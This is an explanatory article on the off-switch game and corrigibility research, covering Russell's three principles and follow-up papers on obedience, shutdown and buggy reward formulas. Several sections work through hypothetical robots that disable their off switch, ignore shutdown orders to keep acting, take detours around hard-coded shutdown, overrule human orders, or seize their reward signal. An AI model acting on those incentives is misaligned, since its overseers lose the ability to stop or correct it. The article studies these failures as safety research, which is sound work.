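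The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions, often called Stein's lemma. Applied to π, it gives the value of waiting as

E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π̇].

If μ is at least 0, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]),

and 1 − E[π] is the probability that H presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is for R to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Then

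Δ = σ²E[π̇] + μE[π] = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|E[π],

and E[π] is the probability that H lets the plan go ahead. In both cases the last term is |μ|Pr(C).

The proof sketch in the conference paper reaches the same formula but swaps the signs of μ for these two cases. The paper's equation for a robot that is certain of U contains the same mistake. As written, that equation would make waiting optimal however badly H chose, which contradicts the result it is supposed to prove. Both results are correct, and swapping the cases fixes their proofs.

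R would expect to lose |μ|Pr(C) if corrections came at random, and it gains σ²E[π̇] because H's decisions depend on U. If H were, on average, more likely to stop a plan the better it was, E[π̇] would be negative and R should never wait.

For a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and an H with β = 1, the gain is about 0.56 and the loss about 0.35. Δ is therefore about 0.21, roughly half its value for a rational H.

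For this model of H, there is also a simple rule for when R should wait:

σ² > 2β|μ|.

When μ ≥ 0, the result follows from writing 1 − π(U) as exp(−U/(2β)) times a factor that is the same for U and −U. Multiplying the bell curve by the exponential moves its center to μ − σ²/(2β) without changing its width. The rest of the expression for Δ is symmetrical, so Δ is positive exactly when the new center is below zero. The same argument works in reverse when μ is negative. In the example above, R should wait if β is less than 2.

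### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to offer the child a prominent off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler is unlikely to understand a problem with the car's driving, let alone respond sensibly.

Suppose the car's belief about the value of driving on has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the toddler's β is 100. The toddler would press the switch almost half the time, almost regardless of the quality of the driving. The gain from waiting is about 0.0025 and the loss is about 4.75, so the car should keep the switch out of the toddler's reach.

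This argument is about judgment, so, as the paper notes, it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But it can apply to a capable adult who isn't paying attention. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he would not want a self-driving car to wait for someone who has to turn their attention back to the road and work out what is going on, because the car's best guess may be better than theirs.

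The formula can favor disabling the switch even when the passenger chooses well. If she is an attentive adult with a β of 1, the car's Δ is about −0.0007, so the car does very slightly better by taking the switch away. This tiny difference is decisive because the game has no penalty for disabling the switch. Even a small penalty would reverse the decision.

Popular accounts of the result often leave out the condition that Harriet always chooses correctly. Quanta Magazine, for example, says Russell and his collaborators proved that Robbie will generally prefer to let Harriet decide unless he is completely certain what she would do. If Harriet makes mistakes, Robbie can be quite uncertain and still do better by ignoring her.

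### How much uncertainty should designers build in?

Uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why making a robot as uncertain as possible is a bad idea. They imagine a designer building a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how the value of an action varies among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what the action is worth to her. The designer could keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat this indication as less reliable than it is.

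In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game," customers got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain increased Δ, its incentive to let a person switch it off, but beyond a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

For example, suppose Robbie has to pick one of five hotels to propose. One is worth +20 to Harriet and the others are worth −10 each, and she has dropped a hint that points to the right one 90 percent of the time. If Robbie gives the hint its proper weight, he proposes the hotel it points to and she accepts 90 percent of the time, so asking is worth 18 on average. Booking that hotel without asking would be worth 17, so Δ is 1.

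Now suppose his designers have made him ignore the hint. He proposes a hotel at random, with a 20 percent chance of picking the right one. Asking is worth 4 and booking without asking is worth −4, so his best alternative to asking is to do nothing, and Δ is 4. His incentive to defer is four times as strong, but Harriet gets an average of 4 instead of 18. With only two hotels to choose from, she would get 10.

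Too little uncertainty causes the opposite problem. If Robbie is certain that the hint is right, he expects 20 whether he asks or not, so he has no reason to let Harriet check his choice. If he also thinks she might refuse by mistake, he will book without asking and get the wrong hotel a tenth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an overconfident agent will be "difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "ineffective".

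In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this part of the paper was about a designer who has to guess β, but he could not recall whether it was better to guess too high or too low. The published section instead varies the robot's uncertainty about U. Filan inferred the effect of a wrong guess from the main result, which is that a robot is less likely to defer to someone it thinks makes more mistakes. A robot that overestimates people's judgment is therefore more deferential, though it may then defer to someone who is wrong.

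### From the slides to the conference paper

The slides for Hadfield-Menell's talk at MIRI in June 2016 already contain most of the mathematics, but they divide the problem into two conditions. A robot is corrigible if it does at least as well with an enabled switch as with a disabled one. It is functional if it does at least as well by working as by switching itself off.

The slides first show why a fixed reward function cannot give a robot a positive incentive to meet both conditions. As with the random switch, leaving the switch working gives the robot a weighted average of the rewards for finishing and for shutdown, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. Unless the two rewards are equal, or the chance of shutdown is 0 or 1, the robot will either disable the switch or turn itself off. According to the slides, the robot will therefore be "either useless or dangerous" for almost any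 reward function.

Hadfield-Menell also considered ways to repair a fixed reward function. One was to penalize the robot for switching itself off, but the designer would have to list every bad action in advance. Another was to make the robot believe that shutdown always happens at exactly the right time. If this belief is true, it is unclear why anyone needs a switch, and if it is false, the robot is wrong about the world.

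The paper replaced the two conditions with a single number, Δ, which is the smaller of the two incentives in the slides, one to be corrigible and one to be functional. The slides also give the result for normally distributed beliefs, with a separate equation for each condition. These equations aren't split into cases by the sign of μ, so they avoid the mistake in the later proof sketch.

The slides include another kind of human error that the conference paper leaves out, in which H is consistently wrong about her own preferences. For example, Harriet might turn down every hotel worth less than +20 to her. Asking her about Russell's hotel would then be worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is still better than booking it outright. Asking and booking would be equally good for Robbie only if she turned down everything worth less than +40.

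Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in November 2016 and revised it in June 2017. The final version appeared that year in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In an earlier draft, they cited Dewey's work on value learners, which they do not mention in the conference paper. They also planned in that draft to study whether R would have an incentive to manipulate H, its source of information about U. They expected the close connection with the value of information to prevent this, but did not prove it.

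### The limits the authors state

The conference paper describes the game as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, that stands in for more complicated situations involving many people and machines, deception, or physical force. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe its main lessons carry over to those situations, but they prove nothing about them. They leave for later work what happens if disabling the switch carries a penalty, R has more options, H is unsure what R plans to do, or there is a second human.

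"The Off-Switch Game" also assumes that H is at least approximately rational and that R's initial belief matches the distribution from which U is drawn. It leaves repeated play and robots with the wrong model to future work. The limitation it calls important is that R learns about U only from H's decision, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and consult that source instead.

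The theorem for rational humans holds for any belief R might have about U. The theorem for noisy humans is narrower because it requires that belief to be a normal distribution, and the paper's examples use one particular formula for H's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any distribution and any formula, on the grounds that the original two are "often not natural assumptions".

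## What are the three principles for beneficial machines, and how do they rest on the game?

The three principles in *Human Compatible* restate the main ingredients of the off-switch game as advice for people who design AI systems. Russell gives them as a numbered list, and has called the first two altruism and humility:

1. Altruism: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." It places no value on its own survival.
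2. Humility: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." It can learn more as it goes along.
3. Learning from behavior: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, however far in the future. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and then choosing between them.

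### From values to preferences

Russell was already using a version of these principles in 2016. In *AI: The Story So Far*, the slides for his talk at MIRI's colloquium, he called them "three simple ideas". The robot's objective was to realize human values, and human behavior was "the best source of information" about them. In his Scientific American article, the principles themselves included the remarks that the machine has no innate desire to protect itself and that it may never become completely certain about human values. The book's list leaves out both remarks.

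He kept the colloquium wording in *Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. That April, in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he explained that by "values" he meant whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, not "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". By January 2019, in another set of slides with the same title as the Asilomar ones, he had replaced "values" with "preferences".

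In economics and AI, "value" means roughly the same as utility, so a pizza has a value. In everyday English, people's values help them resolve moral dilemmas. Russell writes in the book that audiences took the word in the everyday sense, thought he wanted to install a moral code in machines, and asked whose it would be. He wanted machines to predict what each person would prefer, without adopting anyone's preferences as their own. A robot in a vegetarian household should learn not to cook meat there, but it can cook meat for the neighbors if they borrow it for a party.

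The wording about behavior became stronger, from the "best source" of information in 2016 to "the source" in January 2019 and the "ultimate source" in the book. Russell does not explain this change directly, but he gives a reason for it in the book, where he says he thinks it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it could never affect any choice a person might make.

Russell also counts much more than deliberate choices as behavior. For example, a visitor to an empty house could infer from a vase in the middle of a table that the owners don't want it to fall. His 2022 essay also counts commands, permissions, inaction and even social structures.

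A command is therefore evidence about what someone wants, and the machine should not treat it as a goal to achieve whatever the consequences. Suppose Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and sends Robbie for coffee, but the nearest cup is two hundred miles away. Her request suggests that she expected to find coffee nearby at a reasonable price, so Robbie should come back and tell her there isn't any.

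### What each principle does in the proof

In Russell's hotel example, the robot Robbie thinks a room's value to Harriet could be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18. Removing any of the three principles can take away his reason to ask.

The altruism principle makes Robbie's payoff the same as Harriet's. Suppose his designers also gave him 25 points for staying switched on. Booking without asking would then be worth 10 + 25 = 35 to him. If he asked, there would be a 60 percent chance that Harriet would let him go ahead, so asking would be worth 0.6 × (30 + 25) = 33, and he would book the room without asking. Any bonus above 20 has this effect, which illustrates why Russell objects to building in a preference for self-preservation. An altruistic robot might still look after itself, for example because its owner would be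 unhappy about paying for repairs.

The humility principle allows for the possibility that Robbie's plan is bad. If he is certain that the room is worth +10 to Harriet, he gains nothing by asking her. However, the theorem requires more than the principle does. If he thinks the room is worth somewhere between +10 and +60, he is still uncertain about her preferences, but he knows she will accept, so booking and asking are both worth 35. For Robbie to have a positive incentive to ask, he must think the booking could be either good or bad for her.

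Learning from behavior makes Harriet's decision informative. If she canceled bookings at random, Robbie would have no reason to ask, as with the random switch described earlier. Russell sometimes explains the result without this principle. In his Scientific American article, he credits altruism and humility with removing the robot's incentive to disable its switch, and in the TED talk he introduces learning from behavior only after somebody has switched the robot off. But the robot already assumes that a person will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. That assumption links people's behavior to their preferences, so the argument relies on all three principles.

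Robbie must also treat Harriet's behavior as evidence about his payoff, not as the payoff itself. If people provide the reward signal for a standard reinforcement learning system, a sufficiently capable system could do best by forcing them to give it the highest reward all the time, a shortcut known as **wireheading**. In an assistance game, the signal only gives the machine information about how well it is doing, so taking control of the signal would lose that information without increasing the payoff.

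### Why they are not laws for robots

Russell writes that his principles are a guide for researchers and developers, "not intended as explicit laws for AI systems to follow". This distinguishes them from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which they can seem to update. In Asimov's stories, engineers build the laws into robots, which must avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority.

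Russell himself may have added to the confusion. In the TED talk, he called humility a "law" and contrasted altruism with Asimov's law of self-preservation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said Asimov's law was unnecessary. A machine whose only goal is to give people what they want already has a reason to keep itself working when they need it.

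After the TED talk, host Chris Anderson asked whether Russell could replace the principles with a single hardwired law that a robot must comply whenever anyone tries to switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" because a self-driving car would then have to obey even a toddler like the one in the earlier example.

He also thinks a capable machine would find ways around rules. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling a robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies that it could obey this literally and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares the problem to tax law, which people have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years. He thinks it is better to design a machine that wants to defer.

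Russell's machine learns about Harriet's preferences so that it can satisfy them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) contains a different misreading, describing learning about people's preferences as the machines' "only goal". A machine with that goal might study Harriet indefinitely without ever bringing her coffee.

### What "provably beneficial" means

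In his Asilomar slides, Russell outlined a plan for proving that machines are beneficial. Researchers would define a formal problem F and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They would then prove that a person is better off with the robot than without it, and gradually make the assumptions more realistic. Assuming a very good solver matters because the guarantee has to hold as AI improves.

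Russell's January 2019 slides list two theorems for the off-switch game: the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off, and the robot is provably beneficial. The second is easy to prove. Robbie can always switch himself off, which is worth 0 to Harriet, the same as having no robot. If his beliefs about her are accurate, his best option is therefore worth at least 0 to her on average.

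If Robbie books without asking, Harriet gains 10 on average but might get a room worth −40 to her. If he asks and she judges correctly, she never ends up with less than 0, so in this simple case deference guarantees that she will not be worse off.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that net benefit and corrigibility are logically independent, so a robot can have either one without the other. For example, a robot that books good rooms without asking may benefit Harriet on average even though she can't stop it. Another robot might always stop when she tells it to, but only after it has broken something valuable.

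In his 2022 essay, Russell says that robots in assistance games in general have nonnegative value to people, under certain assumptions about their prior beliefs. He eventually wants a much stronger theorem, showing that a machine built from specified learning components is very likely to serve people almost as well as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the components became. In the book, he acknowledges that researchers are a long way from proving this for really intelligent machines, and calls "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise".

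Russell compares relaxing the assumptions to structural engineering. An engineer may start by assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid, which is safe enough if the calculated forces would bend a real beam only slightly. But if large forces push on both ends, a small bend can grow until the beam fails, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation with a flexible beam. Russell says that assuming a rational human is a bit like assuming a rigid beam, but probably much worse, because people are not even close to being rational.

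A proof can also leave out something nobody considered. Engineers have proved that certain systems for sending passwords are secure by assuming that the whole process is digital, but attackers can work out a password from the sound of the keyboard. Similarly, researchers might prove that a machine can't rewrite its own program by digital means, and then find that it can persuade a person to rewrite it.

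### Are preferences the right target?

The off-switch game has one person, Harriet, who knows what she wants and doesn't change her mind. Russell spends a chapter of *Human Compatible* on how real people differ from her. He thinks ordinary uncertainty about one's own preferences is manageable. His example is durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tasted it, so he did not know which group he would be in. Harriet can learn what she likes while Robbie learns about her, and Robbie might predict her reaction to durian from her genes before she tries it.

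Russell finds changing preferences much harder. In 2022 he asked whether a machine should help a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine might also satisfy the altruism principle by changing what people want. If Harriet wants a sea view and the only available rooms face a parking lot, the easiest solution may be to persuade her that views don't matter. He offers no settled answer, and the book calls changing preferences "a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI".

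A machine that affects many people has to balance their preferences. If Robbie is loyal only to Harriet, and her dinner and meeting conflict, he might delay someone's plane to get her out of the meeting. If he cares equally about everyone, he might leave her to cook for herself while he helps hungry people in Somalia, and nobody would buy such a robot. Russell thinks Robbie will need some loyalty to his owner, perhaps with society paying her when he helps other people.

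For decisions on behalf of a group, Russell starts from a theorem by John Harsanyi, whose work on games with private information came up earlier. Under fairly weak conditions, someone acting for a group should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem assumes that the members all have the same beliefs about the future. If they don't, the weights have to shift over time toward the people whose predictions turn out to be right.

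For example, Alice is sure it will rain and wants to see a movie, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both will happily agree to see the movie if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't. Whoever was right about the weather then gets the outing they wanted.

Adding up utilities also requires a common scale. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, though usually not by very large factors, and that machines could estimate them from behavior and neuroscience.

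A machine can learn from people's bad behavior without copying it. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, the machine can learn that he wants them to go to university and help him achieve that in some other way. This doesn't work for people who want others to suffer. Suppose that taking 10 units of well-being from Bob would give 5 units of pleasure to each sadist who hears about it. A machine that maximizes total utility would hurt Bob once three sadists would hear about it, because their total gain of 15 would exceed his loss of 10.

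Harsanyi proposed ignoring such preferences, and Russell cautiously agrees. Designers then have to decide which preferences don't count, so the altruism principle is less simple than it sounds. In his 2019 slides, Russell listed pride and envy alongside sadism as preferences to ignore, since they can also make people happier when others do worse. In the book, he is more hesitant about ignoring pride and envy because they may be essential to self-esteem.

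*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target, partly because they leave out much of what human values mean. If someone prefers one job to another because it is more honest, a ranking doesn't record that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common scale and that a rational agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility. Even if rationality does require this, expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so Russell needs a separate reason to exclude sadistic ones.

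They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should help negotiate them. Robbie might then leave his off switch alone because a good assistant would, whatever he had calculated about the hotel. Nobody would have to estimate Harriet's utility function, but people would have to agree on the standards and express them in a way a capable machine could not exploit.

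*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also relies on agreement, specifically on what the people affected by a decision would accept. Working this out in full often takes too many resources, so the machine would use simpler approximations. Under this approach, Bob could object to being hurt, no matter how many sadists would enjoy it.

Russell's book came out before these proposals, but it shows where he would disagree. It lists a few assumptions without which "we might as well go home", and one is that people have roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future. Without such preferences, Russell thinks, the word "beneficial" would have no meaning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can set worthwhile standards for AI even if their values are less coherent than that.

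### A new model in the standard textbook

Russell could also change how students learned the subject. By 2017, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries were using *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig. In his January 2019 slides, he explained that the first three editions had assumed that people give the machine its objective. In the fourth, the objective would be a latent variable, an unknown quantity that the machine must infer from evidence.

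The fourth edition came out in 2020. Its chapter on simple decisions has a section on unknown preferences that includes the off-switch game, and a later chapter on decisions involving several agents covers assistance games.

The slides also apply the new model to labeling photographs. Programs that do this are typically trained to treat all mistakes as equally bad. If such a program assigns a 95 percent chance that a photograph shows a gorilla and a 5 percent chance that it shows a person, it will choose "gorilla", even though calling a person a gorilla is a terrible mistake.

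A program that is uncertain how much people mind different mistakes might assign a 10 percent chance that this mistake is 1,000 times worse than usual. If an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1, using the label has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 5. If saying "don't know" has a loss of only 1, the program should say it and ask somebody.

Most of the methods in the fourth edition still take the objective as given. In his 2022 essay, Russell wrote that researchers would have to rebuild search, game playing, planning, reinforcement learning and the other established areas of AI without that assumption.

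## Which assumptions does the deference result depend on?

The theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" is about a single decision by a person, H, who always decides correctly. It also assumes that the robot, R, has accurate beliefs about her and loses nothing by asking her. From 2017 on, researchers relaxed these conditions, usually one at a time, and found many cases in which R overrules H or avoids her off switch. Sometimes this is good for H because R is correcting her mistake, but in other cases R has a programming error and H loses her means of stopping it.

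### More than one order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the game to many rounds. In each round, H orders R to take one of several actions, and R either obeys or does something else. An action's value to H is a weighted sum of its features. H knows the weights, which never change, and R has to infer them from her orders. H is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders an action that isn't best for her.

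Suppose Harriet orders either a quiet hotel room or one with a view every day. She is always better off in the quiet room, but each day she has only an 80 percent chance of ordering it. If Robbie always obeys, he books the right room 80 percent of the time. If he instead follows the majority of her orders so far, including today's, he has about a 90 percent chance of being right on the third day and is almost always right after a month.

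On the first two days Robbie has too little evidence to overrule her. On the third day he overrules her 16 percent of the time, which happens when her first two orders agree and the third is different. In the long run he overrules her 20 percent of the time, which is how often she makes a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this. If R acts on the average of the weights, given all the orders so far, it does at least as well in expectation as a robot that always obeys. The best robot is completely obedient only if H is perfectly rational. As R learns the weights, its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are best for H. The more mistakes H makes, the more she eventually gains from R's independence, but the gain comes later because R learns less from each order.

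### Missing and extra features

These results assume that R knows which features matter to H. Milli and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations with 10 actions per round. H's preferences always depended on 10 features, while the number R considered varied from 1 to 20. They set β, which measures how error-prone H is, to 2, and looked at R's behavior at the start, after 10 orders and after 100.

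When R's model included extra, irrelevant features, R was more obedient than it would have been with the correct 10 features. It still earned more for H than a purely obedient robot would have, and it eventually did as well as possible. When the model was missing features, R was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a purely obedient robot.

In an example from the paper, three hotels score −1, 0 and +1 on both size and closeness, the only two features Robbie considers. If Harriet likes these features on balance, the third hotel is best for her, and if she dislikes them, the first is. No set of weights on the two features makes the middle hotel better than both of the others. But Harriet might order the middle hotel because it is the only one with an elevator. Robbie's model leaves out elevators, so he treats her order as a mistake and overrules it, even if it is her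 first.

An extra feature, by contrast, gives Robbie another possible explanation for an order that looks odd, so he is slower to conclude that Harriet is wrong. He eventually learns from further orders that the feature doesn't matter to her. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

The robot in these simulations used the **maximum-likelihood estimate**, the weights that made H's past orders most probable. This takes less computation than averaging over all possible weights, and it makes R at least as obedient to H's first order as any other estimate would. With this estimate, R also ranks the actions the same way even if it misjudges β, which describes how error-prone H is, because a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number. If R averaged over all possible weights, a wrong β could change the ranking,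 because β affects how heavily R counts H's orders against its prior beliefs.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard. R obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. If R has the right features, they nearly always would. If they fail too often, R treats its model as missing something and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, a robot with this safeguard did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

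R can't always use the check to distinguish a person who is making a mistake from one who cares about something R hasn't considered, because, as Hadfield-Menell told Filan, both may behave the same way. He thought designers should let a machine weigh orders against its own judgment only if they were confident that they had identified the relevant features, as they might be for a self-driving car. Otherwise, he thought, they should want it to simply obey, at least for a long initial period.

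### Staying on for the next round

Unlike the orders in that repeated game, shutdown would end the game, which gives R a new reason to resist it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a 100-round game in which R has two possible actions and can ignore an instruction to shut down. R proposes the first action, and H, who never makes mistakes, tells it to shut down because that action would be bad for her.

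R learns nothing about the second action from her instruction. Suppose R thinks this action is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 to her in each round. If R stays on and proposes it in the next round, there is a 50 percent chance she accepts, and R can then repeat the action for the remaining 99 rounds. Staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 × 5 = 247.5 and shutting down is worth 0, so R stays on.

Freedman and Gleave fixed this by letting H say "wait". She can then reject the first action without ending the game, and she will tell R to shut down only if the second action is also bad. R then gains nothing by staying on. They also pointed out that the disobedient robot in the original version pauses and suggests another action instead of carrying out the one H rejected. This is much less dangerous than ignoring her altogether.

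In longer games, R also has more reason to doubt H's decisions, because people find long plans difficult to judge. R could ask about one small step at a time, but Freedman and Gleave thought a household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be practically useless. If asking has a downside, the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

### Other beliefs and other mistakes

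In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis of noisy humans beyond beliefs that follow a bell curve and a single formula for mistakes. They modeled an error-prone H as a rational player who shares R's goals when she judges correctly and has the opposite goals when she judges wrongly.

In their analysis, R's best choice depends on five numbers:

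- p is the probability that the plan is good for H.
- G is the average gain if the plan is good.
- L is the average loss if it is bad.
- r₊ is the probability that H decides correctly if the plan is good.
- r₋ is the probability that H decides correctly if the plan is bad.

Waiting is better than acting when

(1 − p) r₋ L > p (1 − r₊) G.

The left side is the expected loss H would prevent, and the right side is the expected gain she would block by mistake. Waiting must also be better than switching off, which requires p r₊ G > (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L.

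In Russell's hotel example, the room is good for Harriet with probability 0.6, the average gain is 30 and the average loss is 20. If she judges the room correctly with probability r, whether it is good or bad, Robbie should ask her when 8r > 18(1 − r), so she must be right at least 69 percent of the time. In Neth's version, where Robbie is 90 percent sure that she will like the room, the condition becomes 0.5r > 40.5(1 − r), and she must be right almost 99 percent of the time. The threshold is higher because the room is rarely bad, so most of her mistakes would block a good booking.

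The five numbers are enough only if Harriet's chance of making a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Suppose good plans are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and Harriet blocks half of the plans worth 1 but none of those worth 19. She then blocks a quarter of all good plans, whose average value is 10, so the formula gives a loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 per good plan. The true loss is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A robot that relied on the formula would therefore ask her too rarely.

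*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds an earlier step in which H sends R information about her preferences, which R uses to estimate the value of its plan. If H is fully rational, R never disables the switch. If she isn't, R leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and this holds for several models of human error.

### An error in the code

In the cases so far, R overrules H because it treats her judgment as unreliable or lacks some of the relevant features. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers robots that have the right features but combine them with a mistaken formula.

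In one of Carey's scenarios, R chooses between a safe action worth 1 to H and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. H knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and R initially thinks both are equally likely. For example, R might clean the kitchen with soap or bleach. Bleach is worth 2 if H isn't allergic to it (θ = 0) and −50 if she is (θ = 1). There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case R values bleach at 2 + 52θ. R doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong.

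A faulty R always chooses bleach, because by its formula bleach is worth at least 2 and soap only 1. If H protests, R correctly learns that she is allergic, but this raises its estimate to 54. There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent chance that R is faulty and H is allergic. Even if everything goes as well as possible in all other cases, H's average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

She would be better off without the robot.

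Carey then let H tell R to shut down before it does any harm, but left R to decide whether to comply. This doesn't help, because a faulty R assigns 54 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down, so it carries on. If the designers instead hard-code R to obey the command, H can order it to use soap and shut it down if it reaches for the bleach. H then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

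Hard-coding works only if R can't get around the command. If R can reach the bleach by a route where H has no chance to stop it, a faulty R will take that route and H's average result is negative again. Giving R a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so H gets no benefit from them. Carey also tried a simple form of Armstrong's utility indifference, in which R gets as much for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This works if the detour leaves R slightly worse off, but fails if the detour benefits R even slightly, for instance because R can reuse the parts of its shutdown button.

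The theorem doesn't cover these cases because its proof calculates expected value using R's own beliefs. If those beliefs are accurate, R's expected gain equals H's average gain. A faulty R is uncertain about θ but doesn't doubt the formula, so no evidence about θ will correct it. Carey argued that R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

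The ten-order safeguard can fail for a similar reason. In another of Carey's examples, H repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but R's model treats the two as the same action. R predicts her choices perfectly during the trial period and then performs the bad action forever, so if the good action is shutting down, R never shuts down.

Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can check thoroughly, and that R should have no incentive to remove the module even if much of its other code is wrong. He thought such a system was feasible within the Berkeley framework but did not design one.

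In a comment on his post with Freedman, Gleave replied that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. He added that, as far as he knew, the Berkeley researchers had never believed their approach solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. But people need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed, so vulnerability to implementation errors is a more serious gap in a theory of off switches than it would be elsewhere.

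### Information that only the robot has

Even a rational H and a correctly programmed R may do better if R sometimes acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell coauthored, gives an example in which R has some code for deleting files. Only H knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only R knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If R always asks, H can't tell which code it has, so she does best to allow it only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If R runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. R could safely leave every decision to H if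 she knew everything it knew, or if it could tell her everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving H more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make R defer less often, though it never lowers the payoff of the best joint strategy.

### When a robot would rather not know

The comparison between deference and free information relies on Good's theorem, which assumes that agents maximize expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that advanced machines may do neither.

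The choice of decision rule matters mainly when H's answers can mislead R. If H never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off in every possible case, so any sensible rule would recommend it.

In the earlier task that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, Harriet's answers are right 70 percent of the time and Robbie can do as he likes after hearing one. If he maximizes expected utility, he should welcome her answer.

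Now suppose Robbie follows a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, he starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Acting without an answer is then worth −6 + 0.5² × 16 = −2 to him, so he would rather switch himself off. If he hears a "yes", he will act, because the task will then seem worth −6 + 0.7² × 16 = 1.84. Before he asks, however, he sees a 15 percent chance of ending up with −6, a 50 percent chance of 0 and a 35 percent chance of +10. By his rule, asking is worth

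−6 + 0.85² × 6 + 0.35² × 10 = −0.44.

Robbie therefore switches himself off without asking, even though the answer is free, because a wrong "yes" could lead him to do harm. The result is a useless robot, not one that resists control, but the example shows that the value of free information depends on the decision rule.

Neth gives two other reasons why a machine might refuse free information. It might use a range of probabilities where it lacks the evidence for a single figure, or it might doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in general, so real machines would only approximate it, and a sophisticated one would know this. Neth argues that any doubt a machine has about its own updating makes it rational to turn down free information in some situations.

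Another of Neth's objections applies even to a perfect expected-utility maximizer. Suppose Robbie is 90 percent sure that Harriet will like the hotel, and her answer is misleading 2 percent of the time because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself. Letting her decide has an expected utility of about 39.7, compared with 40 for booking the room, so Robbie will book it whatever she says. Good's theorem still holds, since hearing her answer does no harm, but the theorem no longer gives him a reason to defer.

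Designers might try to make Robbie ignore the possibility that people mislead him. Neth replies that such a machine would do badly at many real tasks, including games like Diplomacy, where players negotiate and betray one another.

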